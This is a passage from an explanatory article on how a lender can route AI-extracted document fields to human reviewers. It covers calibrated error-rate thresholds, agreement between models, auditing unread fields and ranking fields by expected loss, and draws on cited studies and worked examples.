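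The patients without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice may have affected the comparison. Jabbour and colleagues had also registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome in advance, while these results concern treatment. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that people work as they would without the system when it withholds its answer. A loan reviewer who sees an empty overtime field among filled ones might conclude that the borrower has no overtime pay. To guard against this, the screen could require the reviewer to enter an amount or confirm that the document shows none.

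### Routing needs a person who can do better

Sending doubtful items to people helps only if people handle those items better than the model does. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly. The majority answer of three people was right on 49.9%. The best rule for using confidence to choose between the model's answer and the majority answer reached 69.3%, 0.4 points better than the model alone.

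A perfect rule would have reached 77.8%, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The confidence scores couldn't identify most of those questions. On questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions where the model was least confident. People answered 28.4% correctly on their own and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. The model alone scored 37.7%. About two thirds of the additional correct answers were on questions the model got right, and the improvement was statistically significant only on those questions.

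When the model's main answer was wrong, people still adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. One of the suggestions could still be correct, and 22% of the adopted answers were, so people adopted a wrong suggestion about 48% of the time. The suggestions didn't measurably reduce accuracy on these questions. People got 24.6% right with suggestions and 19.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

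A loan reviewer with a clean pay stub is in a much better position than these participants, who had no expert training and faced questions that were hard for everyone.

The experiment is also relevant to screens that show reviewers two possible incomes, such as $5,800 and $4,310. Seeing both could prompt a reviewer to ask which is before tax. But participants tended to settle on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. A lender that shows two values should therefore put them in random order.

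### Limiting errors in fields nobody reads

With routing only, the lender needs some way to limit errors among the fields it accepts. Gurram sets out a common procedure and explains how it can go wrong. It needs a sample of documents in which every field is known to be right or wrong, and works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, *α*, for fields that nobody will check.
2. For each possible threshold *t*, count how many sample fields score at least *t* and how many of those are wrong.
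3. Add one to both counts and divide the errors by the fields.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which the result is no more than *α*. If no threshold qualifies, send every field to a person.

In symbols, with *n*(*t*) accepted fields of which *e*(*t*) are wrong, the condition is

$$\frac{1+e(t)}{1+n(t)} \le \alpha$$

Suppose the lender will tolerate errors in 1% of accepted fields. If a threshold accepts 2,000 sample fields and 17 are wrong, adding one to both counts gives 18/2,001, or 0.90%, so the threshold qualifies. If it accepts only 20 fields and all are right, the result is 1/21, or 4.8%, and it fails. Adding one keeps the lender from relying on a very small sample that happens to have no errors.

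Gurram tested the procedure mainly on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. Only 49% of the fields were correct, and *α* was 10%. Gurram repeatedly split the documents in half at random, using one half to set the threshold and the other to measure the result.

Errors cluster within documents. A faded receipt can cause errors in ten fields at once, so those fields provide less evidence than ten fields from different receipts. This clustering roughly halved the effective sample size. In an earlier set of 6,901 fields, the error rate among accepted fields averaged 10.5% and exceeded the limit in half of the tests.

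Another problem arises when engineers use the same fields to build the score and set the threshold. The score looks better on those fields than it will on new ones, so the threshold ends up too low. With a flexible scoring model, the system accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the limit in 95% of tests. Using separate documents for the two steps lowered the error rate to 9.2%, but the system then accepted only 26.6% of fields.

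The procedure can also fail when many fields have exactly the same score, because a threshold must accept all of them or none. This happened when a processing step failed to run, leaving one of the score's inputs at zero for every field. The number of different scores fell from 1,702 to 257. The smallest group the system could accept then had an error rate of 11.4%, so almost nothing qualified. Scores based on agreement across five runs carry the same risk because they can take at most six values.

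Even when the procedure works, it controls the error rate only on average. A lender that wants 90% confidence that its own error rate is below the limit has to accept fewer fields:

| Type of guarantee, with a 10% limit | Fields accepted | Errors among them | Tests over the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
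| The same, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 90% confidence, counting whole documents | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first row uses a better score than the others, so the stronger guarantees don't account for all of the drop in accepted fields. The method in the last row is the only one whose assumptions fit real documents, and it accepted nothing in 19 of 40 tests. A lender with cleaner documents could accept far more fields, but it would want a much lower limit than 10%.

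Three people then independently rechecked 149 accepted fields and found two errors, a rate of 1.3%. This is so far below the limit partly because the automatic comparison used for calibration had counted some correct values as wrong. A lender that calibrates on its own past reviews would have the opposite problem, because errors its reviewers missed would count as correct values. If its reviewers catch 80% of errors, an error rate of 0.84% would look like 0.67%.

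### When several systems agree

Some projects accept a value when several systems agree on it. Naghavi, Hagmann and colleagues (2026) did this with handwritten records of Roman pottery from a site in Austria (*OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata*). They paired each of two text-recognition models with each of two methods of sorting the text into fields, which gave four versions of each record.

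When all four versions agreed on a value, it was right 98.7% of the time. When three agreed, the majority was right only 55.9% of the time, although the researchers labeled these values "high" confidence. When the versions split two against two, a rule chose between the two values, and its choice was right 43.0% of the time. By accepting all three kinds of value, the system could pass 254 of 450 records (56.4%) without review. Of the field values in those records, 95.5% were right.

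That leaves 4.5% wrong, with no reviewer to catch them. Records in the test had six or seven filled fields on average, so if errors were independent, roughly a quarter of the accepted records would contain at least one. It would be better to send a person every value on which the four versions disagree, though the system would then accept fewer complete records.

Naghavi and colleagues warn that agreement may make the system look more reliable than it is. They trained both recognition models on the same 57 records, and one of the sorting methods used the same rules that helped create the answer key.

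*Double Triangle Annotation* gives the usual argument for trusting agreement. If two models have error rates *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ and their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same field with probability *ε*₁*ε*₂. With rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, that is 0.4%. But these rates are per word, and a field with several words is more likely to contain an error.

Independence matters even more. If the correlation between the two models' errors is *ρ*, the probability that both are wrong is

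$$\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 + \rho\sqrt{\varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2(1-\varepsilon_2)}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, this is 2.1%, more than five times as high. Comparing the two models' answers will still expose some of these cases, because the models can be wrong in different ways. But when a page is hard to read, they may well make the same mistake.

On one page in the project, such a mistake got past every check. The directory had split the name "Taibout" with a hyphen at the end of a line, and two models read the hyphen as a faded letter. They agreed on "Taitbout", so the system accepted it. A second pair of models disagreed about the name, so it went to a person, who also chose "Taitbout". The two results matched, so the final reviewer never saw the name.

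### Auditing the unread fields

A lender can find out how many errors it accepts unseen only by having someone check a sample. If the sample of *n* fields is clean, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the 60 clean fields in *Double Triangle Annotation*, this gives the limit of about 5% mentioned earlier. Among the lender's 19,000 unread fields, that limit would allow more than 900 errors. To bring the limit below 1%, an auditor would need 299 clean fields in a row, which is unlikely at the lender's true error rate of 0.84%.

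A larger sample lets the lender estimate the error rate. With one random unflagged field from each of the 1,000 files, the auditor should find about eight errors. Allowing for chance, that is consistent with about 66 to 300 errors among the unread fields. If the lender also knows about the 240 flagged errors, it can estimate flag recall at between 45% and 78%. With 4,000 fields, the range would narrow to about 52% to 68%. Drawing only one field from each file avoids the clustering that weakened Gurram's samples, so the larger audit should use more files.

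Auditors miss errors too. If they catch 80%, they will find about seven of the eight. The lender can plant known errors in the sample to measure the auditors' catch rate, adjust the estimate, and then remove the planted errors. This works best if the audited fields are mixed unmarked into the ordinary queue, because people may check more carefully when they know they are auditing. Mixing them in also gives reviewers a reason to look closely at values that seem right.

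Every random check uses time that reviewers could spend on doubtful fields. Under the earlier assumption, the 1,000 fields just above the threshold contain 60 errors, of which reviewers would catch about 55. Among 1,000 random unflagged fields, they would catch about eight. The lender therefore gives up about 47 corrections to estimate how many errors it is missing. A sensible compromise is to use a small part of the queue for random fields and build the estimate over several months.

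The sample also needs to include enough of the fields that matter most. Suppose a new payroll company's pay stubs lead the system to enter 50 after-tax incomes with high scores, as in the earlier example. A random sample of 60 unflagged fields of all kinds has about a 15% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 95% for a sample of 60 income fields.

### Routing by expected loss

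All these queues treat a wrong income and a wrong middle name as equally serious. A lender can instead rank fields by *expected loss*, which is the chance that a value is wrong multiplied by the cost of missing the error. If *s* is a calibrated score and *C* the cost, the expected loss is (1 − *s*)*C*. Here are four fields with invented costs:

| Field | Score | Cost of a missed error | Expected loss |
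|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Employer's phone number | 0.60 | $2 | $0.80 |
| Middle name | 0.70 | $5 | $1.50 |
| Bank balance | 0.97 | $100 | $3.00 |
| Monthly income | 0.99 | $500 | $5.00 |

A queue sorted by confidence would put the phone number first and the income last, while sorting by expected loss reverses the order. The costs are rough guesses, but they don't have to be precise to rank the fields. An income scored at 0.99 should come before a middle name scored at 0.70 if a wrong income costs more than 30 times as much as a wrong middle name.

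By the earlier cost rule, a check is worthwhile if the expected loss, multiplied by the chance that the check would find the error, is more than the check costs. At $500 per missed error and an 80% catch rate, a 20-cent check of an income is worthwhile unless its score is above 0.9995, so the lender might as well have someone check every income. If each file has one income field, about 950 of them have no flag, and at the average error rate about eight of those are wrong. Checking the 950 would cost $190 and catch six or seven errors, avoiding about $3,200 in losses. The total number of surviving errors would fall only from about 182 to 175, so a lender that counted only errors would see little reason to check them.

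Checking every income, regardless of its score, also protects the lender when the scores are misleading, as with the 50 after-tax incomes from the new payroll company.

The same error can also matter more for one borrower than for another. Suppose the lender rejects applicants whose monthly debt payments exceed 45% of their income before tax. For a borrower who pays $2,200 a month, entering a monthly income of $4,310 instead of $5,800 raises the ratio from 38% to 51%, and the lender wrongly rejects the loan. For a borrower who pays $1,000, the ratio rises only from 17% to 23%, and the decision stays the same. The software could recalculate each decision with other amounts from the pay stub and send the income for an extra check if the result changes.

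A reviewer who checks all the incomes will find that nearly every unflagged one is right, and may start approving them without looking at the pay stub. Having the reviewer type the income before seeing the extracted value would prevent that, as long as the instructions clearly ask for income before tax.
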